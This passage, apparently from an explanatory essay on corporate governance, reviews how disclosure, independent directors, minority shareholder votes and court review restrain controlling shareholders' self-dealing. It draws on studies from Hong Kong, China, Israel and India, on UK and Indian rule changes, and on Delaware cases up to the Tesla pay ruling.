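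Investors clearly valued the law, but the three economists could not determine how much of the gain came at the expense of insiders. Shareholders may have expected insiders to tunnel less or managers to run the companies better.

Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis (2006), in *Tunneling, propping, and expropriation*, examined self-dealing more directly by studying deals between Hong Kong listed companies and their controlling shareholders. When companies announced these deals, their shares did significantly worse than normal, and significantly worse than after announcements of similar arm's-length deals. There was only limited evidence that the companies had traded at a discount beforehand, so most investors apparently had not expected the deals.

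Investors therefore learned something important from the announcements, but existing shareholders bore the loss. The comparison also can't show how many worse deals the disclosure rules prevented, because both groups of companies were subject to those rules.

*Connected transactions and firm value* (Lei and Song, 2011) found further signs of a discount among Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong. Those that made potentially harmful deals with related parties had significantly lower market values relative to their assets. Share returns were also lower for deals that qualified for exemptions from disclosure. Insiders may use the exemptions for their worse deals, or investors may assume that they do.

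Investors in China also responded to new rules before they could have had much effect on companies. *Political Connections and Minority-Shareholder Protection* (Berkman, Cole and Fu, 2008) examines the announcements of three regulatory changes meant to protect minority shareholders. Share prices rose significantly more at companies with a higher value of related-party transactions. The gains reflect what investors hoped the rules would do, and the rules were part of an effort that went beyond disclosure.

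### Effects on the deals themselves

If disclosure restrains insiders, it should make related-party deals fairer or unfair ones less common. *Buy high, sell low* compared the terms of 254 asset purchases and sales in Hong Kong between 1998 and 2000, some with related parties and some at arm's length. Companies paid more when buying from related parties, and received less when selling to them, than in similar arm's-length deals. Apart from audit committees, the corporate governance features the study examined had little effect on prices.

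Hong Kong had rules on connected transactions throughout this period (HKEX dates the first to the 1980s), so disclosure had not been enough to ensure fair prices. The exchange substantially revised the rules in 2004, partly to tighten them, but the study cannot show whether prices improved afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that regulation can reduce the volume of deals, but much of it comes from reforms that did not target related-party disclosure. VoxChina's *China's Successful Securities Regulation to Protect Investors* describes the effects of a Shanghai dividend reform, using companies listed in Shenzhen for comparison. Relative to Shenzhen, related-party financing in Shanghai fell by about 1.14 percentage points of total assets. Such financing includes loan guarantees, which are an easy way to tunnel. For example, a controller's private firm can borrow money with the listed company's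 guarantee and spend it on a risky project for his benefit. If the project fails, the listed company has to repay the loan.

In 2021, China began requiring companies to name specific customers. This rule is a cleaner test of disclosure, though not of related-party deals. *Curbing Opportunism With Transparency* (2026) found that it significantly reduced share sales by insiders. The reduction was larger at companies that kept their customers anonymous than at those that complied, so part of the effect seems to have come from regulators' attention rather than the disclosed names.

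A fall in the number of deals would not prove that tunneling had fallen either. In a large sample of Chinese listed companies, *Are related-party sales value-adding or value-destroying?* (2015) found that related-party sales increased company value, though not in some companies, including those with many directors from the parent and those with high government ownership. A rule that discouraged all such sales would have stopped many useful ones. Comparing prices with those of similar arm's-length deals, as in Hong Kong, is a better test, but an unusual asset may have no similar deal to compare.

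### How insiders get around the rules

The simplest way for insiders to avoid disclosure is to hide their relationship with the other party. Fisman (2014) found signs of this in sales of stakes in partly privatized Chinese companies, by comparing sale prices with the price of the companies' traded shares. Sellers that misrepresented their state ownership to avoid scrutiny by regulators sold at discounts 5 to 7 percentage points larger than other sellers did, and sales to related parties had similar discounts. The state probably lost from these sales, but a controller who hides his ownership of a supplier can cheat minority shareholders in the same way.

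An insider can route a deal through an intermediary that is not a related party. Under IAS 24, a supplier is not related to a company merely because it depends on that company for much of its business. James could have such a supplier buy Seller's trucks and resell them to Buyer at a higher price. The Hong Kong exchange can treat the supplier as a connected person if it has an arrangement with James about the deal, even an unwritten one. India's securities regulator, SEBI, takes a similar approach with its "purpose and effect" test, discussed in *Can An “Unrelated” Party Hide Related-Party Transaction?* (Raje, 2026). In August 2026, Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that SEBI was looking to clarify its rules on related-party transactions and disclosure.

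These broader tests still depend on someone finding the arrangement. Hong Kong requires the company to report it to the exchange, but the person with the most reason to conceal it may run the company. Even so, the exchange published sanctions in six cases in the last quarter of 2025, and Howse Williams' *Capital Markets Quarterly* (2026) lists deals with connected parties and failures to disclose among the violations.

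Insiders can also split a large deal into pieces that each fall below a threshold. If Buyer bought the trucks in three lots, each worth 3.3% of the company, no single lot would reach the 5% at which Hong Kong requires a circular and a vote. The exchange therefore adds together connected deals that are made within 12 months or are otherwise related. It considers whether they involve the same people or parts of the same asset. James would have to wait longer between purchases and make them look separate, which is harder with a fleet of trucks than with consulting fees paid to several firms.

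Some reports comply with the rules but give investors very little information. Hong Kong's independent directors have to state whether a deal is fair and reasonable, on normal commercial terms and in the shareholders' interests, but they can use the same sentence for every deal. A circular gives shareholders more to check, because it has to explain a deal's disadvantages as well as its advantages and include figures where practicable.

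Even a complete and honest report may change only what new investors pay for the shares, while James keeps taking the money. It does not help people who bought their shares before they knew about the deals.

### Disclosure together with votes and lawsuits

It may be unfair to judge disclosure by what it achieves alone. Enriques treats it as one legal tool among several, and the others work better when people know about the deal. In the earlier calculation, where outsiders noticed only half of James's deals, the penalty had to exceed $270 to deter him. If disclosure made them notice every deal, his chance of being caught would double to 0.2, and any penalty above $120 would deter him. Disclosure would make no difference where shareholders can never win in court, so a rule that is valuable in one country can be nearly useless in another.

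This is a good reason not to dismiss disclosure over the Hong Kong prices, but it also makes the case for disclosure hard to test, because supporters can blame any failure on weak courts or votes.

Disclosure can also protect the insider from liability. Djankov and colleagues found that British directors were unlikely to be liable for a deal once independent experts had reviewed it and disinterested shareholders had approved it, unless the company had withheld material information. A full circular gave those shareholders a fair chance to reject James's offer, but it also made a lawsuit harder to win if they accepted and later regretted the price.

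## Approval by independent directors and by disinterested shareholders

A report on the truck purchase is more useful to Buyer's other owners if someone can still refuse the deal. The law can give that power to directors with no stake in Seller, to shareholders with none, or to both. Directors can read the company's papers, question its managers and bargain over the price, but in a controlled company they usually owe their seats to the controller. Shareholders have their own money at risk, but they know less and can normally only accept or reject the board's proposal.

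### Directors who owe their seats to the controller

A director usually counts as independent if he has no ties to the controller or the company apart from his board seat. Delaware judges have refused to treat a director as independent because he owned a plane with the controller. They did the same with a director who had been the controller's close friend for 50 years and worked for a company under the controller's influence.

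Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that such tests miss a tie that every director of a controlled company has to the controller. A controller with most of the votes decides who joins the board and who stays on it. If a director objects to the trucks, James can leave him off the list at the next election and give some other reason, without having to threaten or dismiss him. Buyer's other owners can neither save that director's seat nor remove a director who always agrees with James. A director may also feel grateful to the person who chose him. Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that professional pride and legal duties influence directors too, but point out that corporate law does not otherwise rely on those motives alone. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, compared independent directors to little chimpanzees who can't be expected to stop the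 controller, an 800-pound gorilla who wants the rest of the bananas.

The controller can also offer directors rewards. Lin (2019), in *Beyond Beholden*, criticizes the usual focus on past favors and fear of retaliation. In the published article, Lin (2021) shows that controllers later appoint "independent" directors to senior jobs and board seats at other firms they control. These rewards are more tempting when the controller has many firms and makes the appointments himself. For example, a director of Buyer might hope for a seat at Seller.

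Bebchuk and Hamdani cite studies from Korea, Taiwan, India and China which suggest that appointing independent directors can raise a controlled company's share price. But these directors rarely vote against the controller's deals. In *How Shareholder Voice Shapes Board Agendas*, Malenko, Masulis and Wang (2026) used 10.8 million votes cast between 2005 and 2018 by directors of Chinese listed companies to count how often each kind of director dissented on major related-party transactions.

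| Director | Share of votes in dissent |
|---|---|
| Appointed by the largest shareholder | 0.05% |
| Independent | 0.11% |
| Appointed by a minority shareholder | 0.78% |

Independent directors dissented in about one of every 890 votes, and directors appointed by a minority shareholder in about one of every 130. Both rates are low partly because directors settle most disputes before the meeting, as the seven directors the researchers interviewed confirmed. That would not explain why the minority shareholders' appointees dissented more often. When the researchers compared votes on the same proposal, appointees of larger minority shareholders were still more likely to dissent than independent directors.

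### Directors whom the minority can choose or reject

Bebchuk and Hamdani want some directors, whom they call enhanced-independence directors, to depend on minority shareholders instead of the controller. These directors would have the main say on conflicted deals but no special role in anything else, so the controller could still appoint most of the board and set the company's strategy.

Such a rule has to cover a director's first appointment, his reappointment and his removal before the end of his term. For each decision, the law can leave it to the controller, give the minority a veto, or let the minority decide alone. That makes 27 possible combinations, and several were already in use when the two professors compared them in 2017.

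| Rules | First appointment | Reappointment | Early removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, usual rule | Controller decides | Controller decides | Controller decides |
| United Kingdom | Minority veto | Minority veto | Controller decides |
| Israel | Minority veto | Minority decides | Minority veto |
| American Stock Exchange, 1976 to mid-1980s | Minority decides | Minority decides | Minority decides |

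The American Stock Exchange's rule for companies with two classes of shares let holders of the class with fewer votes elect a quarter of the board. Italy reserves at least one board seat for candidates from the most popular list put forward by minority shareholders.

A veto over reappointment lets minority shareholders remove a director who gave in to the controlling shareholder, but the controlling shareholder can use his own veto to remove a director who stood up to him. Bebchuk and Hamdani therefore propose that both sides approve a director's first appointment and that minority shareholders alone decide on reappointment. Both have advised the Israeli government on rules of this kind, so they are not neutral about the idea.

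The British veto lets independent shareholders delay the appointment of an independent director, but not prevent it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates stock market listings, introduced the veto in 2014, and it is still in force. The FCA's *UKLR 6.2 Requirements with continuing application*, last updated in April 2026, requires both the shareholders as a whole and the independent shareholders to approve an independent director. If the independent shareholders refuse, the company can propose the same person again after 90 days, and an ordinary majority of all shareholders is then enough. James could then elect the director with his own 60%, though the minority's refusal can embarrass him.

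These rights also help only if minority shareholders use them. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a study of Israel in which institutional investors, such as pension funds, did not vote on directors even when they could have vetoed the controller's candidates. In Italy, minority shareholders proposed a list of candidates in only 40% of board elections.

When small shareholders do win a board seat, their director may have more influence than a single vote provides. Malenko and colleagues studied a 2014 change by the Shenzhen stock exchange that made dissent by shareholders with less than 5% much more visible in published vote results than it was in Shanghai's. A Shenzhen shareholder with 4.5% could then embarrass a controller more easily, so a director he had appointed could make a more credible threat in the boardroom. After the change, Shenzhen boards with directors appointed by holders of 4% to 5%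 considered fewer major related-party transactions, relative to similar boards in Shanghai. The estimate implies that one such director on a board of nine reduced these deals' share of all proposals by about 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 6.7%. The uncertainty range is about 0.5 to 3 points, and some of the deals that disappeared may have been fair.

### Counting a majority of the minority

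A shareholder vote avoids the problem of who appoints the directors. Its strength depends on which deals need a vote, whose votes count, and what total they are measured against.

Most rules exempt small deals and routine business. Israel requires a vote on related-party transactions outside the ordinary course of business, while Hong Kong and India set thresholds by size. Rules also differ on whose votes they exclude. Under India's rule, no related party of the company may vote in favor, even if it is not involved in the deal (KPMG, *SEBI notifies revised RPT industry standards*, 2025). A narrower rule might exclude only James and Seller and let his other companies vote.

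Suppose approval requires a majority of the votes cast. James holds 60% of Buyer and can't vote. The other shareholders hold 40%, and holders of 70% of those shares vote, so the votes cast come to 28% of all Buyer's shares. James needs more than half of these votes, so owners of 14% of Buyer's shares can block the purchase.

Now suppose that one of those voters is a businessman with 5% of Buyer who hopes to sell James an office building. He has no interest in the trucks, so he counts as disinterested, and he votes yes. The opponents still need 14 points, but only 23 remain, so 61% of the other voters have to oppose the deal rather than half. If v is the percentage of all shares that vote and h is the friendly holder's percentage, the share of the other voters who must oppose is

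(v / 2) / (v − h)

| Turnout among the other owners | Votes cast, as % of all shares | Needed to block | Share of the remaining voters who must oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 20 | 57% |
| 70% | 28 | 14 | 61% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 30% | 12 | 6 | 86% |
| 25% | 10 | 5 | 100% |

If turnout falls below 25%, James's friend can approve the deal alone. A controller therefore benefits from low turnout as well as from friendly shareholders, and has good reason to place a few percent of the shares with people who will be loyal to him but have no formal tie to him.

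Lawmakers could instead require a majority of all the minority's shares, whether or not their owners vote. James would then need more than 20 of the 40 points. If the owners of 28 points vote, that is over 71% of the votes cast, and every owner who forgot to vote would in effect vote no. The rule would protect a passive minority from bad deals but also defeat many good ones.

### Israel's 2011 reform

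The effect of a shareholder vote is hard to measure because a controller who expects to lose one will not propose the deal. A count of rejected deals leaves out those he dropped or improved beforehand. In Delaware, a controller can choose to hold a vote in return for less strict review in court, so the companies that hold votes may also differ in other ways from those that don't.

Israel's reform avoided much of this problem because it forced controllers to seek approval for something they already had. Yafeh, Fried and Kamar (2018), in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Tunneling*, studied how the reform affected the pay of controllers and their relatives who worked as managers or directors. Before 2011, any such pay above a low legal limit needed the support of only a third of minority shareholders, and the approval never expired. Afterwards, it needed the support of a majority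 of them, renewed every three years.

In Buyer's case, James's son would have needed just over 9 of the 28 points cast to get his salary approved permanently under the old rule. With the friendly businessman's 5 points, he would have needed less than a fifth of the remaining votes. Under the new rule he needs more than 14 points, and his salary stops if he doesn't get them by the deadline.

The researchers collected 16,880 yearly pay records for about 4,900 executives at 554 companies on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange, from 2008 to 2015. They left out financial firms and companies with a second listing abroad. Executives with no family tie to the controller served as the comparison group, because their pay had not needed the minority's support and the reform did not change that. The equation was

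ln(pay) = executive's own average + year effect + β × (tied to the controller, 2011 or later) + company size and profit + error

The first two terms control for lasting differences between people and for whatever affected everyone's pay in a given year. The coefficient β measures how the pay of controllers and their relatives changed after the reform compared with that of other executives.

By this measure, the reform lowered their pay by 13% to 17%. The median stayed at about 1 million shekels (roughly $250,000), so most of them did not take large cuts. On this estimate, someone who earned 1 million after the reform would have earned about 1.15 to 1.2 million without it. The effect was about 20% at companies that had little time to prepare because an approval ran out in 2011.

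Some individuals' pay fell much more. Rami Levy, who controlled and ran a supermarket chain, had to halve his bonus to win the vote, which reduced his total pay by 26%. The pay of Ilan Ben Dov, who chaired a cellular holding company, fell by 83%. Of the 773 approvals by a majority of the minority, 36% came with a cut in total pay, about twice the rate for other kinds of approval.

Other controllers and relatives dropped off their company's list of best-paid executives. About 6% did so each year before the reform and 9% to 12% did afterwards, while the rate for other executives did not rise. The increase was largest among those who had missed the deadline for a vote. In about 50 of some 300 cases, the executive kept his position but worked for little or no pay. In about 30, someone without a tie to the controller took over the job, which had almost never happened before. At one wireless technology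 firm, the controller and his son, the chief executive, both announced that they would leave. The pay estimates cover only those who stayed on the list, so they understate the full effect.

The reform could have affected pay in the comparison group. If companies tie their executives' pay together, a cut for the controller also lowers the others' pay, and the estimate understates the true effect. The estimate would overstate the effect if companies raised other people's pay to make the controller's look modest, but Yafeh and colleagues saw no sign of this. Average pay in the comparison group was only 2% higher after the reform, while the average Israeli wage rose by 12%. However, their estimates were smaller and less certain for the two best-paid executives in each company.

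There are two other reasons to be cautious about this result. The cuts were not concentrated on people who earned more than their company's size, industry and profits could explain, as they should have been if shareholders had used the vote to find and correct overpayment. Shareholders may have known things that aren't in the data, or they may have cut fair salaries as readily as excessive ones. Companies that cut pay also did not become significantly more valuable relative to their assets, although a salary is small compared with the value of most listed companies.

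Pay is also easier to vote on than a fleet of trucks, because shareholders can compare salaries across companies and the three-year deadline forces the controller to seek approval again. With the trucks, James chooses whether and when to ask for approval. The study found that related-party transactions other than pay fell by about half relative to assets at 108 of the largest companies, which also makes it unlikely that controllers replaced their lost salaries with other deals. But this figure had no comparison group, and the researchers could not tell how fair each deal was. Israeli courts may have become more lenient in the same years, in which case fewer deals could have transferred just as much money to controllers.

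### India's vote on related-party transactions

India is a better test of shareholder votes on ordinary company deals. In 2009, a scandal at Satyam, exposed partly by suspicious related-party transactions, increased concern about the families that control most large Indian companies. The Companies Act of 2013 and a similar rule from the securities regulator, SEBI, then required companies to get advance approval for large related-party transactions from shareholders without a conflict. Li (2022), in *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation*, summarizes a *Journal of Accounting Research* study of this change.

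Li first looked at 348 votes on such deals in the two years after the rule took effect. In 34 of them (9.77%), more than a quarter of the eligible votes were cast against the deal, compared with 0.56% for other resolutions at the same companies. The difference comes partly from excluding the controller's votes, but minority shareholders also opposed these deals more often than other proposals. Dissent was higher at companies with more financial related-party transactions, more foreign institutional investors, and lower profits.

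To test whether the rule deterred deals that never came to a vote, Li compared companies the rule was likely to affect with companies it was less likely to affect. The first group substantially reduced its related-party transactions as a share of assets, compared with the second group. Share prices rose on news that made the rule more likely to pass. After the rule took effect, the link between a company's related-party transactions and its profits became more favorable in the affected group, as expected if the vote had stopped bad deals and let good ones through. Foreign institutions also bought more shares.

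The groups in this study are less clear-cut than in Israel. The companies most exposed to the rule were bound to differ from the others beforehand, and they may have responded differently to other changes in those years. The Companies Act was a broad revision of company law, so investors may have welcomed its other changes as well as the vote. Still, if the vote had no effect, it would take several coincidences to produce the price gains, the fall in deals and the more favorable link between deals and profits.

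### Passive voters, hold-outs and lost deals

People often doubt that shareholders will study a deal before voting on it. If Buyer overpays by $100, someone with 1% of its shares loses $1, and reading the circular can prevent that loss only if his vote decides the outcome. The results from China seem to support this doubt. Malenko and colleagues found that shareholder meetings rejected only about 2% of related-party transactions. But that was several times the 0.57% rejection rate for all proposals, and where companies reported small shareholders' votes separately, about 8% of those votes did not support the deals.

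Shareholders may rarely reject proposals because they are inattentive, or because controllers propose only what will pass. The Israeli pay cuts support the second explanation, at least where institutions hold many of the shares. Rami Levy gave up half his bonus before the vote, a concession the final count would not have shown. Li adds that a large vote against a deal can hurt the reputation of the controller and the directors even when the deal passes.

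Hold-outs are the opposite problem. Suppose the trucks are a bargain for Buyer, but an investor with 14% of its shares threatens to vote no unless James buys something from him at a high price. The investor would be using his vote to benefit himself at the expense of the other minority shareholders. Bebchuk and Hamdani consider this danger for directors elected by the minority, and don't think it defeats their proposal. If the purchase would make Buyer $100 richer, the investor would forgo $14 by blocking it, so James may believe the threat is a bluff.

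An investor also needs a large stake to make the threat. In the Chinese companies, the largest shareholder held 36% on average, the second-largest 9.6% and the third-largest 4.2%. If 70% of the shares outside the largest holder's stake vote, blocking a deal takes 22.4% of the company's shares, so the second and third holders would need many allies. If only 40% vote, it takes 12.8%, and the two of them can do it together. Low turnout therefore gives a hostile blockholder more influence over the vote, just as it does a shareholder friendly to the controller.

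Votes may also prevent some good deals. Li notes that managers might stop looking for complicated but useful transactions if they expect shareholders to misunderstand them. In Enriques's example, the controller who wanted to buy an unfinished project from his own company's laboratory would have a lot to explain. If a bad deal costs the minority $40, as the trucks did, and a good one brings it $10, the vote is worth having if it stops more than one bad deal for every four good ones it prevents. No one has directly counted both the bad deals stopped and the good deals lost. The rise in Indian share prices suggests that investors expected to gain on balance, but it is weak evidence about companies where good deals with the controller are unusually important.

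The controller can also shift to deals that don't need a vote, by keeping them small or calling them routine. Regulators counter the first tactic by adding up deals with the same party over a year. Malenko and colleagues argue that a vote on some deals can restrain others too, because minority shareholders who dislike a deal that the board can approve alone may retaliate by opposing the controller's other proposals. In their data for Shenzhen, deals that needed no shareholder vote became rarer at companies where a holder of 4% to 5% had a director on the board. But the fall was about as large at companies with directors appointed by holders just above 5%, whom the 2014 change was not meant to help, so some of it probably had another cause.

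### The United Kingdom drops its vote

Until July 2024, companies in the premium segment of the London market needed approval from their independent shareholders for related-party transactions that reached 5% of the company's size on any of several measures. The Financial Conduct Authority then replaced the vote with board approval and disclosure.

In its policy statement of that month, the FCA reports that of the 26 consultation responses that addressed the proposal, about 11 supported removing the vote and 15 objected. The objectors, mainly investors, said that the vote was a check on the board and protected the value of their shares, and that investors would think less of the British market without it. Companies complained of the cost and uncertainty of waiting for shareholder approval, and pointed out that other countries did not require it. The FCA accepted that independent shareholders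 would lose their power to veto a deal, but thought the remaining safeguards were strong enough and comparable to those in other major markets. Hong Kong and India, however, still require a vote.

FCA's *UKLR 8 Equity shares (commercial companies)* contains the current rules, last updated in April 2026. For a deal of 5% or more, the company has to

- get its board's approval, without the conflicted directors;
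- get written confirmation from a sponsor, an adviser approved by the FCA, that the terms are fair and reasonable for shareholders;
- announce the deal as soon as possible after the parties agree on the terms.

The announcement must name the related party and give the price. It must also state that the board considers the deal fair and reasonable, but the FCA does not expect the board to explain why, because it thinks an explanation could seem to limit the statement. Shareholders would therefore have little information with which to question the price of the trucks. The threshold at which a shareholder counts as a related party has also risen from 10% to 20% of the votes, so someone with 15% can deal with the company without triggering these rules, unless he is a related party for another reason.

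Under these rules James could not vote on the purchase as a director, but the two directors he had appointed could, if they had no other tie to him or Seller. The sponsor is a more serious obstacle, because it is answerable to the FCA for the care it takes. But Buyer chooses the sponsor, and one sponsor firm warned the FCA that a company that got an unwelcome opinion might seek a more favourable one from another sponsor. The sponsor's independence is therefore also in doubt, though less so than the independent directors'.

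James might avoid the rules altogether. They don't apply to deals in the ordinary course of business, which, under the FCA's guidance, are likely to include capital spending that maintains the existing business or expands it in line with a strategy the company has already announced. James says that Buyer needs the trucks to expand its sales. But the size of the deal, how often the company has made similar ones, and whether shareholders could reasonably have expected it also matter under the guidance. A purchase worth a tenth of Buyer's assets, from a company that James owns and that is closing its stores, ought to fail that test, although Buyer's board would make the initial decision.

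### India raises its thresholds

India still requires shareholders to vote on large related-party transactions, but it has made these votes rarer at large companies. Until late 2025, shareholders voted on a transaction if it exceeded 10 billion rupees or 10% of the company's yearly turnover, whichever was lower. Mondaq's *Recalibrating Corporate Governance* describes the graded scale that replaced this test, and Saraf and Partners' *Strengthening and Streamlining LODR Compliance* dates its start to December 18, 2025. The threshold is now 10% of the first 200 billion rupees of turnover, plus 5% of the next 200 billion and 2.5% of anything above that, up to a maximum of 50 billion rupees.

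| Yearly turnover (billion rupees) | Old threshold (billion rupees) | New threshold (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 400 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 45 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 50 |

The limit has not changed for companies with a turnover below 100 billion rupees. For larger companies, critics had complained that the old limit forced shareholders to vote on routine dealings within a corporate group. SEBI tested the new scale on the 100 largest listed companies, and Vinod Kothari's *Repetitive Overhaul* (2025) gives the results. These companies put 235 related-party deals to a vote in the financial year 2023–24 and 293 the following year. The new scale would have required votes on about 95 and 119, a fall of 60%.

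Holding fewer votes may improve their quality, if investors facing hundreds of resolutions a year had been approving most of them with little scrutiny. But turnover is a poor measure of how much harm a deal can do. A trading company with annual sales of 1,000 billion rupees and a profit margin of 4% earns 40 billion a year. Its controller can now do a deal worth 44 billion, more than the company's annual profit, without asking the other shareholders. *Consultation paper on proposals for ease of doing business*, a response from NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, objected to setting the thresholds by turnover alone.

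## Court review after the deal, compared with approval before it

If a deal is too small for India's voting threshold, or a British company needs only its board's approval, shareholders who think the price unfair can still go to court. A judge often knows more than voters did, because a lawsuit can bring out emails, valuations and testimony, but the money has usually changed hands by then. Legal systems therefore differ in how much they rely on approval before a deal or court review after it. Delaware's judges and legislators have changed how much the state relies on each several times since 1983.

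### How a Delaware court tests fairness

Suppose Buyer is a Delaware company that paid Seller $100 too much for the trucks, and only James and his son approved the purchase. Another Buyer shareholder brings a derivative suit on Buyer's behalf in the Court of Chancery, where a judge who specializes in such disputes decides the case without a jury.

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges normally do not second-guess directors who had no conflict and took reasonable care. The shareholder therefore has to allege facts suggesting that James controls Buyer and gained something from the deal that the other owners did not. James and the directors must then prove that the deal was entirely fair. Redburn, Ginsburg and Friedmann (2026) call this test exacting in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions*. Fairness depends on disputed facts,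 so a judge can seldom dismiss the case at the start, and the shareholder's lawyers usually get to read Buyer's documents and question witnesses.

The test has two parts, fair dealing and fair price. Fair dealing covers the timing of the deal, who proposed it, how the parties structured and negotiated it, what the directors knew, and how they and the shareholders came to approve it. The judge would ask whether anyone at Buyer bargained with James, and whether the board knew that Seller was closing stores and had no use for the trucks. Fair price covers everything that affects value, such as what dealers charge for similar trucks and how much Buyer could earn with them. The judge weighs both parts together. Experts may disagree widely about a price, and a judge is more likely to accept the defendants' figure if someone independent negotiated it.

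A judge who expects a deal to prove unfair can block it before it closes. Afterwards, the judge can award damages or rescind the deal, so that Buyer returns the trucks and gets its money back. If Seller repays the $100, everyone is back where they began. If James has to pay it himself, he gets $60 of it back through his stake in Buyer. With the $30 he made on the deal, he ends up $10 behind, because Seller's other owners keep their $10. This penalty is so small that if James has a one-in-ten chance of losing in court, he can still expect to make $26 from the deal.

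Court review after a deal can lead to very large judgments. In 2005, Grupo México owned about 54% of the copper producer Southern Peru and sold it a stake of more than 99% in a Mexican mining company. In 2011, a Delaware judge found that Southern Peru had overpaid and ordered Grupo México to pay more than $2 billion, including interest. A committee of directors had negotiated for Southern Peru, but the judge found that they had a "controlled mindset" and looked for ways to justify Grupo México's proposal instead of asking whether Southern Peru needed the deal.

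### France's exception for normal terms

French law relies more on approval, but the company initially decides whether a deal needs it. Under the Commercial Code, the board must authorize a deal with an insider in advance, the auditors must report on it, and shareholders then vote without the insider. Ordinary business on normal terms is exempt from all three steps.

James could therefore call the truck purchase normal and skip the vote. But if a court later disagrees, it can cancel the purchase because the board never authorized it, provided there is proof that the purchase harmed Buyer. A plaintiff generally has three years to sue, starting when the deal comes to light if James concealed it. If James follows the full procedure, a court can cancel the deal only for fraud.

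French companies rarely skipped the vote, because a controller who is confident that the price is fair loses little by asking for one, and skipping it leaves the deal open to challenge in court. Where lawsuits are rare, the exemption from the vote is riskier for the other owners.

### A right to refuse or a right to fair compensation

*The Efficiency of Controlling Corporate Self-Dealing* (2003), by the law professor Zohar Goshen, compares the two approaches by the kind of right each gives shareholders. A minority vote lets them refuse a deal at any price, as a homeowner can refuse to sell. Under entire fairness, the controller can go ahead without their consent if he pays what a court considers fair, so their position is more like that of a driver who can claim the cost of repairs after someone dents their car.

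The choice between prior approval and later review also affects who gets the gain from a good deal. Suppose the trucks are worth $100 to Seller and $130 to Buyer. If Buyer's other owners can refuse the deal, James may have to offer a price that gives them part of the $30 gain, such as $115. If they can only claim compensation afterward, he can charge $130 and argue that Buyer got what it paid for. If he expects the judge to overestimate the trucks' value to Buyer by a fifth, he can charge $156. Buyer then loses $26, of which its other owners bear $10.40.

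Either rule can also prevent good deals, because voters mistakenly reject some under a vote and controllers drop others under court review for fear that a judge will make a mistake. Goshen argued that the better rule depends on whether obtaining consent or going to court costs more. An invented example shows what the comparison must include. Controllers propose 100 deals, of which 20 would each cost the minority $40 and 80 would each bring it $10. A vote lets 6 of the bad deals through, blocks 8 good ones, and costs $1 per deal. Court review leaves 10 bad deals in place, deters 4 good ones, and leads to lawsuits over 15 deals, at $20 each.

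| Cost to the minority | Vote | Court review |
|---|---|---|
| Bad deals that survive | 6 × $40 = $240 | 10 × $40 = $400 |
| Good deals lost | 8 × $10 = $80 | 4 × $10 = $40 |
| Cost of deciding | 100 × $1 = $100 | 15 × $20 = $300 |
| Total | $420 | $740 |

With these numbers the vote costs less, and the court would have to stop 18 of the 20 bad deals to match it. But if controllers had placed enough shares with friends to get 14 bad deals through the vote, the two rules would cost the same. No one has measured all of these quantities for a real country, so lawmakers can use the theory to see what to look for, but not to choose between the rules.

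A vote takes weeks, whereas the Southern Peru judgment came six years after the sale. Delay also exposes the judge to hindsight. If Buyer's expansion fails and the trucks stand idle, a price that looked reasonable at the time may look foolish in court. Judges try to consider only what people could have known when they made the deal, but they cannot forget how it turned out. One advantage of the delay is that evidence the controller kept from voters may have come to light.

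Court review also depends on skilled judges. Goshen and Stein (2025) argue in *Leaving Delaware?* that the main skill of a specialized corporate court is knowing which cases to dismiss. Shareholders can replace incompetent managers, so courts should leave bad business decisions alone and step in when there is a conflict of interest. The argument for stepping in is especially strong at Buyer, where the other owners can't outvote James. By 2020, 25 American states had set up specialized business courts, but a new court has few past rulings to guide companies.

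If courts vary this much, the best rule probably varies too. Pacces (2011), in *Controlling the Corporate Controller's Misbehaviour*, concludes that effective strategies against self-dealing differ from country to country. Some economists would let the parties write their own rule. Gutierrez and Saez prove, in a formal model, that a long-term, option-based contract limiting what the controller can take can be more efficient than existing regulation, though someone would still have to enforce it.

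A shareholder vote doesn't remove the need for a court. If James hides the trucks' faults or secretly pays a shareholder to vote yes, a judge has to decide whether the vote should count.

### From Weinberger to Match

Delaware law on these questions developed largely through cases about buyouts of minority shareholders. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the case that set out the two parts of entire fairness, Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and bought the rest at $21 a share. Two directors who served both companies had used UOP's information to conclude that any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal. They did not tell UOP's other directors or its minority shareholders, who approved the sale. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the minority shareholders' vote did not count because it was uninformed, and that the deal had been unfair. It also suggested that the result might have been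 different if independent directors had negotiated for UOP.

In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), a committee of independent directors negotiated with Alcatel, which held 43% of Lynch, but gave in when Alcatel threatened to take a lower offer directly to shareholders. The court ruled that approval by an independent committee or by a majority of the minority shareholders shifted the burden of proof to the plaintiff but did not end fairness review. This gave controllers little reason to risk a vote, because a shareholder could still sue over a fair deal and hope for a settlement.

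In the 2014 *MFW* case, the court gave insiders a stronger reason to seek approval before a deal. A company owned by the investor Ronald Perelman held 43% of M&F Worldwide and offered to buy the rest. Before any bargaining over price, it promised not to proceed without the consent of both an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders. The court held that a deal with both protections qualified for business judgment review, so a suit over the price would normally fail at the start.

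In *Match Group* (2024), a case about the dating-app company's separation from its controller, IAC, the Delaware Supreme Court settled a dispute over whether controllers needed both approvals for deals other than buyouts. It decided that they did, and that every member of the committee had to be independent. James would therefore have needed both approvals to avoid a fairness trial over the trucks. The law firm Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes *Match* as an expansion of fairness review that alarmed companies, although the court said it was applying existing law.

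### The Tesla pay case

Elon Musk's pay at Tesla did more than any buyout to turn court review into a political dispute. In 2018 Tesla's board and shareholders approved a plan that gave Musk options on about 1% of the company's shares for each $50 billion increase in its value. Musk met every target, which made the options worth about $56 billion. A shareholder with nine shares sued. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick cancelled the entire plan after finding that it was unfair and that Musk had controlled the process, although he held only about 22% of the votes.

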